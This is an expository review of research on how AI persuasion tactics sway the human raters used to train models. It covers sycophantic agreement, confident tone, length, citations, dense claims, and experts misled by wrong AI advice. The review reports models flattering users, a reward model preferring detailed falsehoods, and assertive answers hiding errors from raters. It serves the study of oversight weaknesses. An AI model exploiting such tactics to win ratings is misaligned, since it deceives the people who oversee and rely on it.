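Newer models may also make more claims by default. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reused a persuasion prompt from the 2025 experiments with a newer model and counted 2.01 claims per message, up from 0.70 in the earlier data. The newer model probably explains the increase, but this wasn't a controlled comparison.

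### Changing minds and prompting action

Increasing claim density is the most effective known way to change people's *attitudes*, but it is less effective at getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask UK adults to sign real petitions. The second of two experiments compared eight strategies. Providing information about the issue had the smallest effect, raising signing by 16.2 percentage points, though the most effective strategy, a combination of them all, raised it by only 23.7. Across the 15 conditions in the first experiment, success at changing attitudes had almost no correlation with success at getting signatures.

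Rating an answer is also an action, so the attitude results may not apply to it. But a rater has to choose one of the answers, whereas someone who supports a petition may not bother to sign it, so what moves supporters to sign may be irrelevant to raters. Neither kind of experiment shows which tactics win good ratings; that requires studies of raters themselves.

### Ten rounds with the same persuader

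Hired raters read far more AI answers than most people do, so they might learn to resist them. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to this idea. Participants took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Many of them chatted during the quiz with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned a bonus for success. The software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer to each question.

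When Claude argued for an answer, participants chose it 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% when a human persuader did. When Claude argued for wrong answers, participants got 55.1% of those questions right, while people who took the quiz alone averaged 70.2%.

Liu and colleagues link part of Claude's advantage to words that express complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "definitely". This doesn't look like a general explanation, because in the contest with debaters and canvassers, the AI used fewer such words than the humans and still won.

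Claude's lead over human persuaders began at about 13 percentage points and shrank by about one point with each further question, to roughly four by the tenth. Human persuaders showed no such decline. Claude's decline was significant only when it argued for wrong answers. After participants had confidently resisted one of these wrong answers, their overall rate of agreement with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%.

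Familiarity alone therefore doesn't seem to have made people resistant. They became warier after catching Claude arguing for something they were sure was wrong, and a rater who has no time to check claims will catch fewer errors. Answering ten questions with one persuader that argues for the wrong answer half the time is also quite different from spending months rating answers that are mostly sound.

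If a rater comparing two AI answers learns to trust every AI answer less, both scores in the Bradley-Terry model fall by the same amount and the same answer wins. To change the result, the rater has to distrust a particular tactic, for example by noticing that answers full of statistics often contain invented ones.

### The "public" were crowdworkers

Hackenburg and colleagues recruited the participants in their experiments through Prolific, a website where people do online studies for money, so they weren't a random sample of voters. The 2025 paper calls them crowdworkers. Liu and colleagues also recruited on Prolific, and Anthropic found most of its early raters on Mechanical Turk, a site with a similar workforce. This doesn't prove that the same individuals do both jobs, or that today's specialist raters resemble either group. But for the early crowdworker raters at least, the sceptic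 can't assume that research on "the public" describes very different people.

The experiments differ from rating work more in their tasks than in their participants. In the political experiments, participants gave their own opinions, with no guidelines to follow and no penalty for believing something false. The quiz was closer to rating work because accuracy affected participants' earnings, and Claude still misled many of them. However, they were not allowed to search the web, which hired raters can often do if they have time.

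## Are trained raters and experts harder to mislead?

Experts judge AI answers differently from crowdworkers, and within their own field they catch some errors that other people miss. But in experiments, doctors gave up correct answers because an AI disagreed with them, and hired programmers who had most of an hour per task caught far fewer planted bugs than an AI did. Expertise seems to help most when the question is in the rater's field and the rater has the time and tools to check the answer, but paid rating work often provides neither the time nor the tools.

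### How often do experts and crowdworkers disagree?

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examines how much the choice of rater matters by reanalysing MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six language models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts had judged each comparison. Jha kept only the 2,885 comparisons on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. The crowdworkers' verdict still differed from the experts' on 23.6% of these comparisons. The two groups picked opposite winners on 9.2% of the 2,885, and in the remaining disagreements one group called a tie while the other picked a winner.

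Jha treats 9.2% as a minimum because raters tend to be unanimous on the easier comparisons. Over the full dataset, the share of opposite winners ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on the rule for turning a split pair into a single verdict, so the exact number isn't very reliable.

The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of comparisons, so a developer who hires one expert per answer gets a verdict that a second expert would share only about half the time. Better written criteria may not fix this. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make a small language model imitate nine experts who had scored business proposals. Adding an expert's own stated criteria to a description of their background made the imitation less accurate for seven of the nine. The experts wrote their criteria after scoring, so they may have been rationalising, but they may also have been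 using knowledge they couldn't easily put into words.

Despite this disagreement, the six models ranked in the same order under expert and crowd verdicts. Jha shows that this was partly luck. Two of the models were only 0.8 percentage points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping places. With ten models, at least one would probably have changed rank.

A reward model is trained on individual comparisons, so a stable ranking is only weak evidence that disagreements between experts and crowdworkers are harmless. The disagreements matter if they are consistent, for example if experts reliably reject some kind of false claim that crowdworkers accept. Jha's figures don't measure how much of the disagreement is consistent.

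Jha also had three openly available AI models judge a sample of the comparisons. All three agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. This may be because the models' developers had trained them on crowdworkers' preferences, but Jha couldn't test that.

### Comforting answers

The disagreement has a clearer direction on emotional support, where crowdworkers are more generous than experts. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, collected ratings of 200 conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another offered support. Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of 21 measures.

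Experts and crowdworkers sometimes read the same words in opposite ways. When one supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different", the experts considered it dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everyone has, but one crowdworker thought it validated the person's emotions. In 48% of the conversations that the experts judged dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding. No two experts ever disagreed in that way. Some of the crowdworkers had an hour of training, but it did not eliminate the difference.

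It isn't clear that the experts were right, though. The people who had asked for support also rated the replies they received on six measures, and their ratings were closer to the crowd's than to the experts'. Kumar and colleagues suggest that both groups may have inflated their ratings to seem agreeable. But if a reply is meant to make someone feel understood, that person's opinion is some evidence of whether it succeeded.

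A more worrying gap concerns answers that take the user's side. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts from people venting or asking for advice. The model replied to each post with no assigned role, as a close friend, and as a licensed therapist. It was more likely to endorse the poster's account of what had gone wrong or who was to blame when replying as a friend, and more likely to offer another way of seeing the situation when replying as a therapist.

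The researchers then showed 90 of the replies to 94 US adults, with questions that listed the behaviours to look for. Two raters with clinical training independently coded 60 of these replies. By majority vote, the lay raters caught only 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both trained raters had marked. They also rated the friend and the therapist about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4.

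The endorsement wasn't obvious to these lay raters, even though they were judging replies to strangers. The experiment doesn't show that trained raters would have marked it down, because Chi and colleagues didn't ask them to rate helpfulness. Even the trained raters agreed only moderately about what counted as endorsement (0.40, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Endorsement can also be the right response, since the other person is sometimes to blame.

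Kumar's and Chi's AI judges came close to the experts, whereas Jha's were closer to the crowdworkers. This may be because Kumar's and Chi's judges applied detailed definitions of particular behaviours, while Jha's gave an overall preference. An AI grader might apply an expert's definitions fairly well but still produce preferences similar to a crowdworker's when it isn't given definitions.

### Disagreement is not resistance

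None of this shows that experts are harder to persuade. To measure resistance, an experimenter has to change one thing about an answer and see how much the rating changes.

Suppose crowdworkers give an answer 7 out of 10 and experts give it 5. The experimenter adds an invented citation, and the scores rise to 8 and 6. The experts give the lower score both times, but the citation misled both groups equally. If they compared the two versions, both groups would prefer the one with the invented citation, and training on either group's choices would teach the model to invent citations.

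Conversely, two groups might agree about every ordinary answer but react quite differently to a trick neither has seen before.

It is easier to tell whether someone has been misled when the question has a correct answer. People can disagree about which of two chatbot replies is better, or how warm a message sounds, simply because they want different things. But a doctor who changes a correct diagnosis to a wrong one after reading an AI's advice has made an error, whatever their preferences. Medicine therefore provides some of the best evidence on whether expertise protects people from being misled, although a doctor taking advice isn't doing quite the same job as a rater.

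### Two routes to persuasion

A standard theory in psychology, proposed by Richard Petty and John Cacioppo in the 1980s, suggests when expertise should protect people from being misled. In this theory, people process a persuasive message by one of two routes. On the central route, they weigh the arguments, which requires both ability and motivation. If either is missing, they tend to take the peripheral route and rely on cues, such as whether the source seems expert or the text reads smoothly. The same person can use both routes within a few minutes. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) points out that a chatbot can supply reasons for the central route and fluent, confident prose for the peripheral one.

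A cardiologist who has 15 minutes to compare two 500-word answers about heart failure will spot it while reading if one answer recommends ten times the usual dose of a common drug, because cardiologists already know the usual dose. But if the other answer cites a recent trial that the cardiologist hasn't read, finding the trial and checking its results could easily use up the rest of the session.

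The cardiologist will probably check one or two such claims and judge the others by whether the terminology is right, the result sounds plausible, and the rest of the answer was correct. These cues are harder to fake than the ones a layperson uses, but a model trained on a great deal of medical literature can produce them. The cardiologist may also be less motivated than in a clinic, where a mistake could hurt a patient.

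An older experiment shows how much cues can sway professionals. In 1973, Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly reported hiring an actor to lecture psychiatrists, psychologists and other educators as Dr Myron Fox. The lecture, on applying game theory to medical education, was deliberately full of contradictions and meaningless statements, but most of the audience rated it favourably. However, the listeners were not experts in game theory, and no comparison group heard a sensible lecture in the same style.

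Experts can be misled even in their own field. People's estimates drift towards a number they have just seen, an effect called anchoring. In 2006, Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack published an experiment in which German legal professionals rolled a pair of dice, loaded to total three or nine, before proposing a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled nine proposed about eight months on average, compared with about five for those who rolled three.

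Hiring people who like to think hard may not prevent such effects. Carrillo and colleagues had 770 Italian adults discuss climate change, health misinformation or maths anxiety with an AI once a week for four weeks. Participants who enjoyed effortful thinking reported more change of opinion, though trust in AI was a stronger predictor. The result is only a correlation based on self-reports, and participants' conviction in their original positions mostly did not change.

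However, the finding fits the theory that people who enjoy thinking should respond more to arguments, since AI persuades largely by supplying factual claims. But the arguments were not always sound. An automatic classifier flagged logical fallacies in 14.5% of the AI's messages.

Knowing little about a subject doesn't always make people easier to persuade. Li, Chen and Demartini (2026), in *The Impact of AI Generated Content on Decision Making*, gave people information on everyday topics and on topics that require some knowledge of chemistry. Participants were less likely to change their opinions about the chemistry topics. People can ignore an argument they can't follow and keep their existing view, but raters have to choose between two answers even when they don't understand them.

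### Doctors who receive wrong advice from AI

Training people to be critical of AI does not seem to be enough. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations and conventional medical resources as they wished. Half received sound recommendations for all six cases, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three.

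The doctors with sound advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning across all six cases, compared with 73.3% for those with flawed advice. Only three cases had errors in the advice, so if those errors did no harm in the other three, the gap on the flawed cases was about 23 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the gap was presumably larger among those who read the advice.

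The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap could come from help that only one group got, rather than harm from the errors. Other experiments suggest that the harm is real. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy below baseline.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience helped a good deal, but the very experienced radiologists still got more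 than half of these cases wrong.

That sequence resembles rating work in one respect. A rater who sees hundreds of sound answers has good reason to relax, and will be less alert when a bad one appears. But few current models would make serious errors in 30% of routine answers, so the experiment is better evidence of how people respond to an error than of how often they encounter one.

Advice seems to influence experts more on difficult cases. In *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification of liver cancer*, a 2020 experiment, pathologists working alone classified 76% of the hardest cases correctly. When they had the AI's help and it was wrong, they classified 31% of the hardest cases correctly. For easier cases, the figures were 92% and 65%. Persuasion may not explain all of this drop, because the cases an AI gets wrong may be harder for people too.

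Researchers can avoid that problem by recording the same person's judgment before and after the advice. If $I$ is someone's initial estimate, $A$ is the advice and $F$ is the final estimate, then

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{F - I}{A - I}$$

Suppose a pathologist first estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are cancerous, then sees an AI's estimate of 60% and settles on 50%. The pathologist has moved halfway toward the AI's estimate, so the advice has a weight of 0.5. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites an average weight of about 0.3 for advice in general, and about 0.54 for family doctors who used an AI to assess cancer risk.

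In one experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, then did so again at least two weeks later, this time seeing an AI's estimates. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate did. Giving it that much weight can be reasonable, because if two estimates are about equally reliable and their errors are independent, their average is better than either. The AI did improve the experts' overall performance, but in about 7% of cases, experts abandoned a correct estimate after seeing bad advice.

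### When the wrong answer has citations

Wrong advice can be harder to resist when it comes with evidence. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw an AI's answer and the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported the AI's answer, and could then change their own.

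Overall, the AI raised physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases, however, the physician had been right and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where none of the citations looked supportive, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did.

The passages were real text from guidelines and a textbook, but they couldn't actually have supported a wrong answer. Many presumably discussed the right disease or drug without settling the question. The physicians had the text in front of them and were told to judge whether it supported the answer, but it still misled them. So they weren't just reacting to the presence of a citation, as someone on the peripheral route might.

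The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign supportive-looking citations at random, so physicians who already doubted their own answer may have been readier to see support for the AI's. The physicians had less than two minutes per question and were told not to consult anything else, which is about as close as the medical literature gets to the conditions of a hurried expert rater.

Explaining an AI's reasoning doesn't reliably keep experts from being misled. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning didn't eliminate the effect.

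The experiment in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* gives the sceptic some support. When an AI gave physicians a biased answer, their own diagnoses often failed to improve or got worse. But the physicians tended to rate those answers neutrally or negatively. An answer can apparently interfere with an expert's thinking even when the expert doesn't approve of it, and feedback training rewards approval. Doctors who want help with a diagnosis may also be less suspicious than raters whose job is to find faults.

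### Programmers and planted bugs

In an OpenAI experiment, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. Other contractors then reviewed the code for faults. These reviewers came from the same pool that supplied ratings for training ChatGPT, so this experiment, unlike most, tested actual hired raters.

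They worked in much better conditions than Google's contractors. They had a median of five years' experience programming in Python, spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review, and could run the code, consult manuals or decline a task. They still caught far fewer of the planted bugs than AI critics did.

McAleese and colleagues mainly attribute the missed bugs to reviews with too few comments. They also found that reviewers sometimes didn't know the software library involved, and that some bugs were hard to find. The bugs were probably harder to find than those in ordinary AI code, because the people planting them were instructed to choose ones that an AI critic missed at least once in three attempts. But nobody had written these answers to persuade the reviewers, and a model that had learned which mistakes reviewers overlook could do more damage.

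A second opinion didn't help much. When OpenAI gave a second rater answers that a first rater had called flawless, the second rater marked them down substantially only 6% of the time. When an AI critic had flagged a problem in an answer, raters who saw the critique marked down 24%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the second covers only answers the critic had flagged. The critic also reported some bugs that didn't exist, and a few raters may have believed it. But raters could still confirm many of the faults once the critic pointed them out, which suggests that the first rater had missed them through lack of attention or knowledge, and that a second rater with the same habits would tend to miss them too.

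### When does expertise help?

The radiologists' results suggest that experience protects against being misled, and Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often. But the expertise that helps can be very narrow. OpenAI's reviewers had five years of Python experience and still didn't know every library, and a cardiologist may be little better than another doctor at judging an answer about skin disease.

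Having less time can increase errors even when nobody is offering advice. *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes* of medical image readers cites a study of trained laboratory staff who screened slides for abnormal cells. When their time per slide fell from 5 minutes to 3.7, their false negative rate rose from 3.8% to 7.0%. In the pathology experiment, time pressure made experts rely more heavily on the AI and make larger errors when they followed its wrong advice, though they didn't abandon correct estimates more often.

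The last condition is a practical way to check. People defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify, according to the same review of medical education. A programmer can run a function on a few examples to see whether it works, but those tests may not reveal a security flaw. A lawyer can look up a case in a minute with the right database, but may have no good way to check it without one.

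Expert raters should make some tactics useless, including crude errors in their own subject and technical-sounding nonsense. But a model that gets no reward for stating an obviously wrong dose could still get one for citing a real guideline that doesn't quite support its claim, and users also find this second kind of error harder to notice. Developers could estimate how many errors get past their raters by planting known errors in answers from each specialty and counting how many the raters catch under normal time limits.

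## Which persuasion tactics also work on hired raters?

Hired raters reward confident prose, longer answers and detail they haven't checked. They also reward agreement, but mostly when they wrote the question themselves. Threats and bribes almost certainly fail. Stories and personal tailoring add little even with the public, so there isn't much of an effect to carry over to raters.

The effect of several of these tactics depends on whether the rater wrote the prompt. An *asker* rates answers to their own prompt, while an *onlooker* rates answers to a stranger's. Tactics that appeal to a rater's opinions or pride should work much less well on onlookers, but tactics that exploit a lack of checking should work about as well.

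### Agreement and flattery

Agreeing with people doesn't persuade them of anything new, but it is an obvious way to win their approval. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its effect in the helpfulness part of Anthropic's rating data. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more polite, or closer to the user's own views. They then fitted a model of the raters' choices:

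$$\Pr(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha_1\phi_1 + \alpha_2\phi_2 + \dots + \alpha_{23}\phi_{23})}}$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer $A$ has more of feature $i$, −1 if $B$ has more, and 0 if they are equal. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much the raters' choices favoured that feature. This is the Bradley-Terry model with the gap between two scores split into 23 parts. It correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices that weren't used to fit it, which made it about as accurate as a large reward model that Anthropic trained on the same data.

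Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer won, although an authoritative tone was sometimes stronger. Truthfulness also helped. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, from 50% to 56%, but the effects combine. An answer with four features at that maximum would win 72% of the time.

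Anthropic's early crowdworkers made these choices, and they had written the messages themselves. The result is therefore good evidence that people reward agreement in replies to their own messages, but we can learn little from it about contractors who read someone else's conversation.

Sharma and colleagues also had crowdworkers judge answers written for someone else. For each of 266 common misconceptions, an imagined user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. One answer agreed with the user and argued for the falsehood, and a reward model had scored it highest of 4,096 drafts. The other answer explained why the user was wrong. Five crowdworkers without internet access judged each pair. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The easiest group included the claim that sound can travel through a vacuum, and the hardest included the claim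 that it's dangerous to wake a sleepwalker.

So these onlookers didn't favour agreement for its own sake. When they chose the agreeable answer, it was probably because its argument convinced them, and a false answer to a neutral question could have convinced them too.

More recent data come from Meta. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to score how much the answers in three sets of human ratings agreed with the user, from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). The last column of the table covers cases where the user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter. It gives the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

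| Ratings | Raters | Preferred answer more agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Gap when the user is wrong on a moral or personal matter (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Paid workers rating replies in their own chats | 35.5% | 24.9% | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website where people compare models | 28.4% | 19.8% | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Recruited annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 |

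In the remaining comparisons, the two answers were equally agreeable. When one was more agreeable, it won about 59% of the time in the Anthropic and Chatbot Arena data, and 52% in Community Alignment.

Chatbot Arena's visitors asked questions for their own reasons, while Anthropic paid its workers to hold conversations. That may explain why the visitors favored agreement so much more than the workers did when the rater was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Flattery may not work on raters who don't care about the answer, even if they wrote the prompt. The comparison is rough because the datasets contain different questions, and some of these slices may have little more than 100 comparisons, few enough for chance to move a gap by ten points. On moral questions where the evidence or expert opinion was divided, the visitors and the paid workers were much closer, at +19.6 and +14.7.

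Much of the preference for agreement is also reasonable, because users are often right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues separately flagged answers that agreed when they should have corrected the user. Preferred answers had this fault more often, but only by 2.3 points in Anthropic's data, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. They had the opposite fault, challenging a user who was right, less often, by 2.5, 4.1 and 0.7 points. Raters seem to dislike mistaken corrections at least as much as they like mistaken agreement.

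The user's attitude also mattered. In Chatbot Arena, users who were right and had signalled that they didn't want disagreement favoured the more agreeable answer by 21.8 points. Users who were wrong but had signalled that they were open to correction favoured the less agreeable answer by 3.5 points.

These gaps may be underestimates. Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other AI graders and again found that raters preferred agreement in all three datasets. But the graders often disagreed about which answer in a pair was more agreeable, and random grading errors would make a real preference look smaller.

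Onlookers have less reason to reward flattery than the person being flattered. In the Reddit experiment by Chi and colleagues, lay raters gave little extra credit to replies that tended to take the poster's side. But they also failed to notice many of the endorsements, so onlookers can't be relied on to penalize this kind of agreement.

### Confident tone

Confidence is a useful signal in everyday life because people who know a subject usually sound surer of it, but a language model can sound sure about anything. Guidelines that tell raters to check facts should help, but only if raters follow them.

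Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*. They first examined how different errors affect an overall rating. Workers from Prolific read answers to requests to summarise a news article, describe a product, or explain how to do something. One group scored each answer from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, and a different group checked the same answers for ten types of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the request, such as changing what the news article had said, lowered it much less.

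The workers also struggled to judge one quality at a time. The researchers planted some answers that a model had written for a different prompt. Workers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, even though the instructions said to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a quick impression of an answer, which then affects how they judge its details.

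In the main experiment, the researchers gave five models a hidden style instruction that made some answers cautious and uncertain and others authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers checked 1,500 answers, and the researchers, acting as the experts, carefully checked 300 for each type of error. The table shows how often each group reported two of those types, excluding refusals.

| Style of answer | Factual errors: crowdworkers | Factual errors: researchers | Repetition: crowdworkers | Repetition: researchers |
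|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 3.2% | 5.1% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 1.2% | 10.5% |

The researchers counted about twice as many factual errors in assertive answers as in cautious ones, but the crowdworkers reported less than a third as many in assertive answers as in cautious ones. The error rate the crowdworkers reported was 57% of the researchers' rate for cautious answers and 9% for assertive ones.

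The instructions told workers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. But the job paid £0.60 per pair of answers, and the median rate was just over £13 an hour, so the typical worker spent less than three minutes on each pair. In that time, they had to read both answers and check each one for seven types of error, so most can't have looked up much.

Time for searching doesn't explain the results for repetition, though, because anyone can spot repetition just by reading. The crowdworkers still missed far more of it when the writing was assertive. Complex language had a similar effect. When the models used long words and technical terms, the researchers found repetition in 15.2% of answers and the crowdworkers in 3.2%. An impressive style seems to make people read less critically, as well as less inclined to check.

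The researchers' figures are less certain than the crowdworkers'. The researchers knew what they were testing, could see which answers sounded assertive, and checked only about 60 answers in each style. Their rates of 12.5% and 24.6% probably correspond to around six and 14 faulty answers. But the crowdworkers could be right only if telling the models to sound authoritative made them *more* accurate, which is hard to believe.

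These workers hadn't written the prompts and had no real stake in the answers, though they were asked to imagine they had sent the prompt when giving overall scores. A confident tone can evidently sway raters without appealing to their vanity. It also swayed Anthropic's raters, who had asked the questions themselves, since an authoritative tone was sometimes the best predictor of their choices.

Assertive answers also got higher overall quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that assertiveness could raise the scores, or good answers may come across as more assertive. Their evidence on missed errors is stronger because they deliberately changed the tone of the answers.

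A confident tone might also change how capable a rater thinks the model is. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) found that priming people with different beliefs about an AI agent's abilities significantly changed which behaviour they preferred. The study looked at agents choosing actions, though, and a chatbot's tone may not have the same effect.

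Written criteria offer some protection. When Hosking and colleagues asked workers to check for specific errors before giving an overall score, the scores followed those errors more closely. Good ratings can also reduce how much a model rewards style. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared a reward model before and after its developers added Anthropic's ratings to its training data. On a scale of roughly −8 to 6, eloquent text's lead over comparable plain text fell from 1.40 points to 0.81.

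Current chatbots make fewer simple mistakes than those in the 2023 experiment. The raters' weakness may therefore matter more now, because the remaining errors are harder to notice even in plain prose.

### Length and formatting

Researchers have known for years that raters tend to choose longer answers. In the 2020 experiment on text summaries, controlling for length removed part of the apparent improvement from human feedback. By 2023, Saito and colleagues had found a link between length and preference in Anthropic's ratings. Hosking and colleagues found that their Prolific onlookers also preferred longer answers, until the answers became repetitive. They also cite an analysis in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. The analysts attributed this preference to ChatGPT's wordy,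 chatty style.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews the later work and reports the same preference for longer answers across several ways of collecting ratings, but its size varies widely. In the ratings that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analyses, the winning answers averaged 956 characters and the losing ones 940, about three words fewer. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI graders that also collected human judgments, people comparing the relevance of Hindi answers favoured the longer one 85.6% of the time, the strongest preference among the languages tested.

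These figures are compatible because they measure different things. If the two answers in most pairs are nearly the same length, the average winner will be only slightly longer than the average loser, even if raters always choose the longer one. The share of pairs that the longer answer wins is a better measure of how raters behave.

Even that share doesn't show that length itself raises ratings, since longer answers often contain more. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), researchers generated texts of different quality, and the better text in a pair was almost always longer. Always choosing the longer text would have picked the better one 99.3% of the time. The human annotators picked it 66.9% of the time, so they can't have been relying on length alone. Twelve of the annotators then judged some of their pairs again, this time with a weaker text that was longer than the excellent one. The researchers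 concluded that even this couldn't isolate the effect of length, because lengthening a text may also add useful analysis.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) avoids much of the difficulty with a narrower definition, under which a preference for longer answers is a bias only if length can make a wrong answer beat a right one. Raters who prefer a full explanation to a one-line reply would then be choosing reasonably. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes attempts to remove the preference altogether. These weakened the link between length and reward, but also made reward models worse at predicting raters' choices, especially when people had good reason to want a longer answer.

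The preference for length looks less harmless in medicine. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that winning answers to clinical cases were systematically longer than losing ones and tended to do worse on the safety parts of a rubric. This doesn't prove that length caused the bad choices, but it does suggest that safety wasn't why the longer answers won.

*Reward Bias Substitution* cites research reporting that RLHF dramatically amplifies a slight preference for length in the rating data. Three extra words in the average winning answer make little difference to a reader, but the trained model can produce answers much longer than any the raters compared.

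There is less evidence on formatting. One of Sharma's 23 features was whether an answer had a clear structure, so its effect on Anthropic's askers can't have exceeded the six-point maximum. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where people compare chatbots, lists emojis and a conversational style among the things that might sway votes. It also warns that some visitors may not read both answers carefully, and that the opening of an answer may have too much influence. It doesn't measure any of these effects. Formatting is visible at a glance, so it probably influences hurried raters, but this is a guess.

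Raters tended to choose longer answers whether or not they had a personal stake. This was true of Anthropic's raters, who wrote their own prompts, and of Hosking's, who didn't.

### Specific claims and citations

Packing a text with claims helps to persuade the public. The tactic ought to be riskier with hired raters, because their guidelines penalise false claims, but the actual risk depends on how many claims the rater checks.

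Suppose one claim in five is false, and a rater has time to check three claims chosen at random. If the answer makes five claims, one of them false, the rater will miss the error 40% of the time. If it makes 20 claims, four of them false, the rater will miss all four errors 49% of the time. The longer answer is slightly less likely to be caught, even though it contains four times as many false claims. Raters don't choose claims at random, and an experienced one will check the suspicious ones, but a fixed time limit still favours answers with more claims than anyone can check.

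Citations have a similar advantage, because they make a claim look as if someone has already checked it. They swayed Anthropic's crowdworkers, who were asking questions, even when the links were dead. They also swayed the dermatology physicians in Chanda's experiment, who were answering exam questions, so the tactic doesn't seem to depend on one kind of rater.

Sharma and colleagues included support from references and citations among their 23 features, so its average effect in that data was at most about six points. The feature measured how well supported an answer looked, so it couldn't separate real references from invented ones. The answers also came from 2022 chatbots, whose references were probably worse than those a current model can produce.

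Detail swayed the reward model for Claude 2, an early Anthropic chatbot, even when the detail was false. The reward model had learned partly from human ratings. In comparisons of answers about misconceptions, it preferred a detailed falsehood 95% of the time when the truthful answer was just a short denial, such as "I don't think that's right". When the truthful answer gave an explanation, it usually won, though the falsehood still won 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions. Truth therefore helped mainly when both answers were detailed.

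None of this evidence isolates the effect of the number of claims on hired raters. The experiments that counted claims measured changes in political attitudes, and most rating data record only length. So far, the evidence that citations sway raters is stronger than the evidence that the number of claims does. A direct test would vary the number of facts in one answer, keep its length and tone the same, and measure which version hired raters prefer.

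### Stories, emotion and moral appeals

Stories and moral appeals did little to persuade the public, so they probably don't persuade hired raters either. A moral appeal may also break the guidelines if those require the model to stay neutral.

Warmth is different because it can be part of what the user needs. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. A rater who uses the second definition isn't being tricked when they reward a kind reply.

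The reward model may be more susceptible to persuasion tactics than the raters are. Revel and colleagues studied a reward model that gave higher scores to text with positive sentiment. When they rewrote answers to sound more positive, its scores often diverged further from the human raters' choices. Training could therefore reward a cheerful tone even if the raters were indifferent to it.

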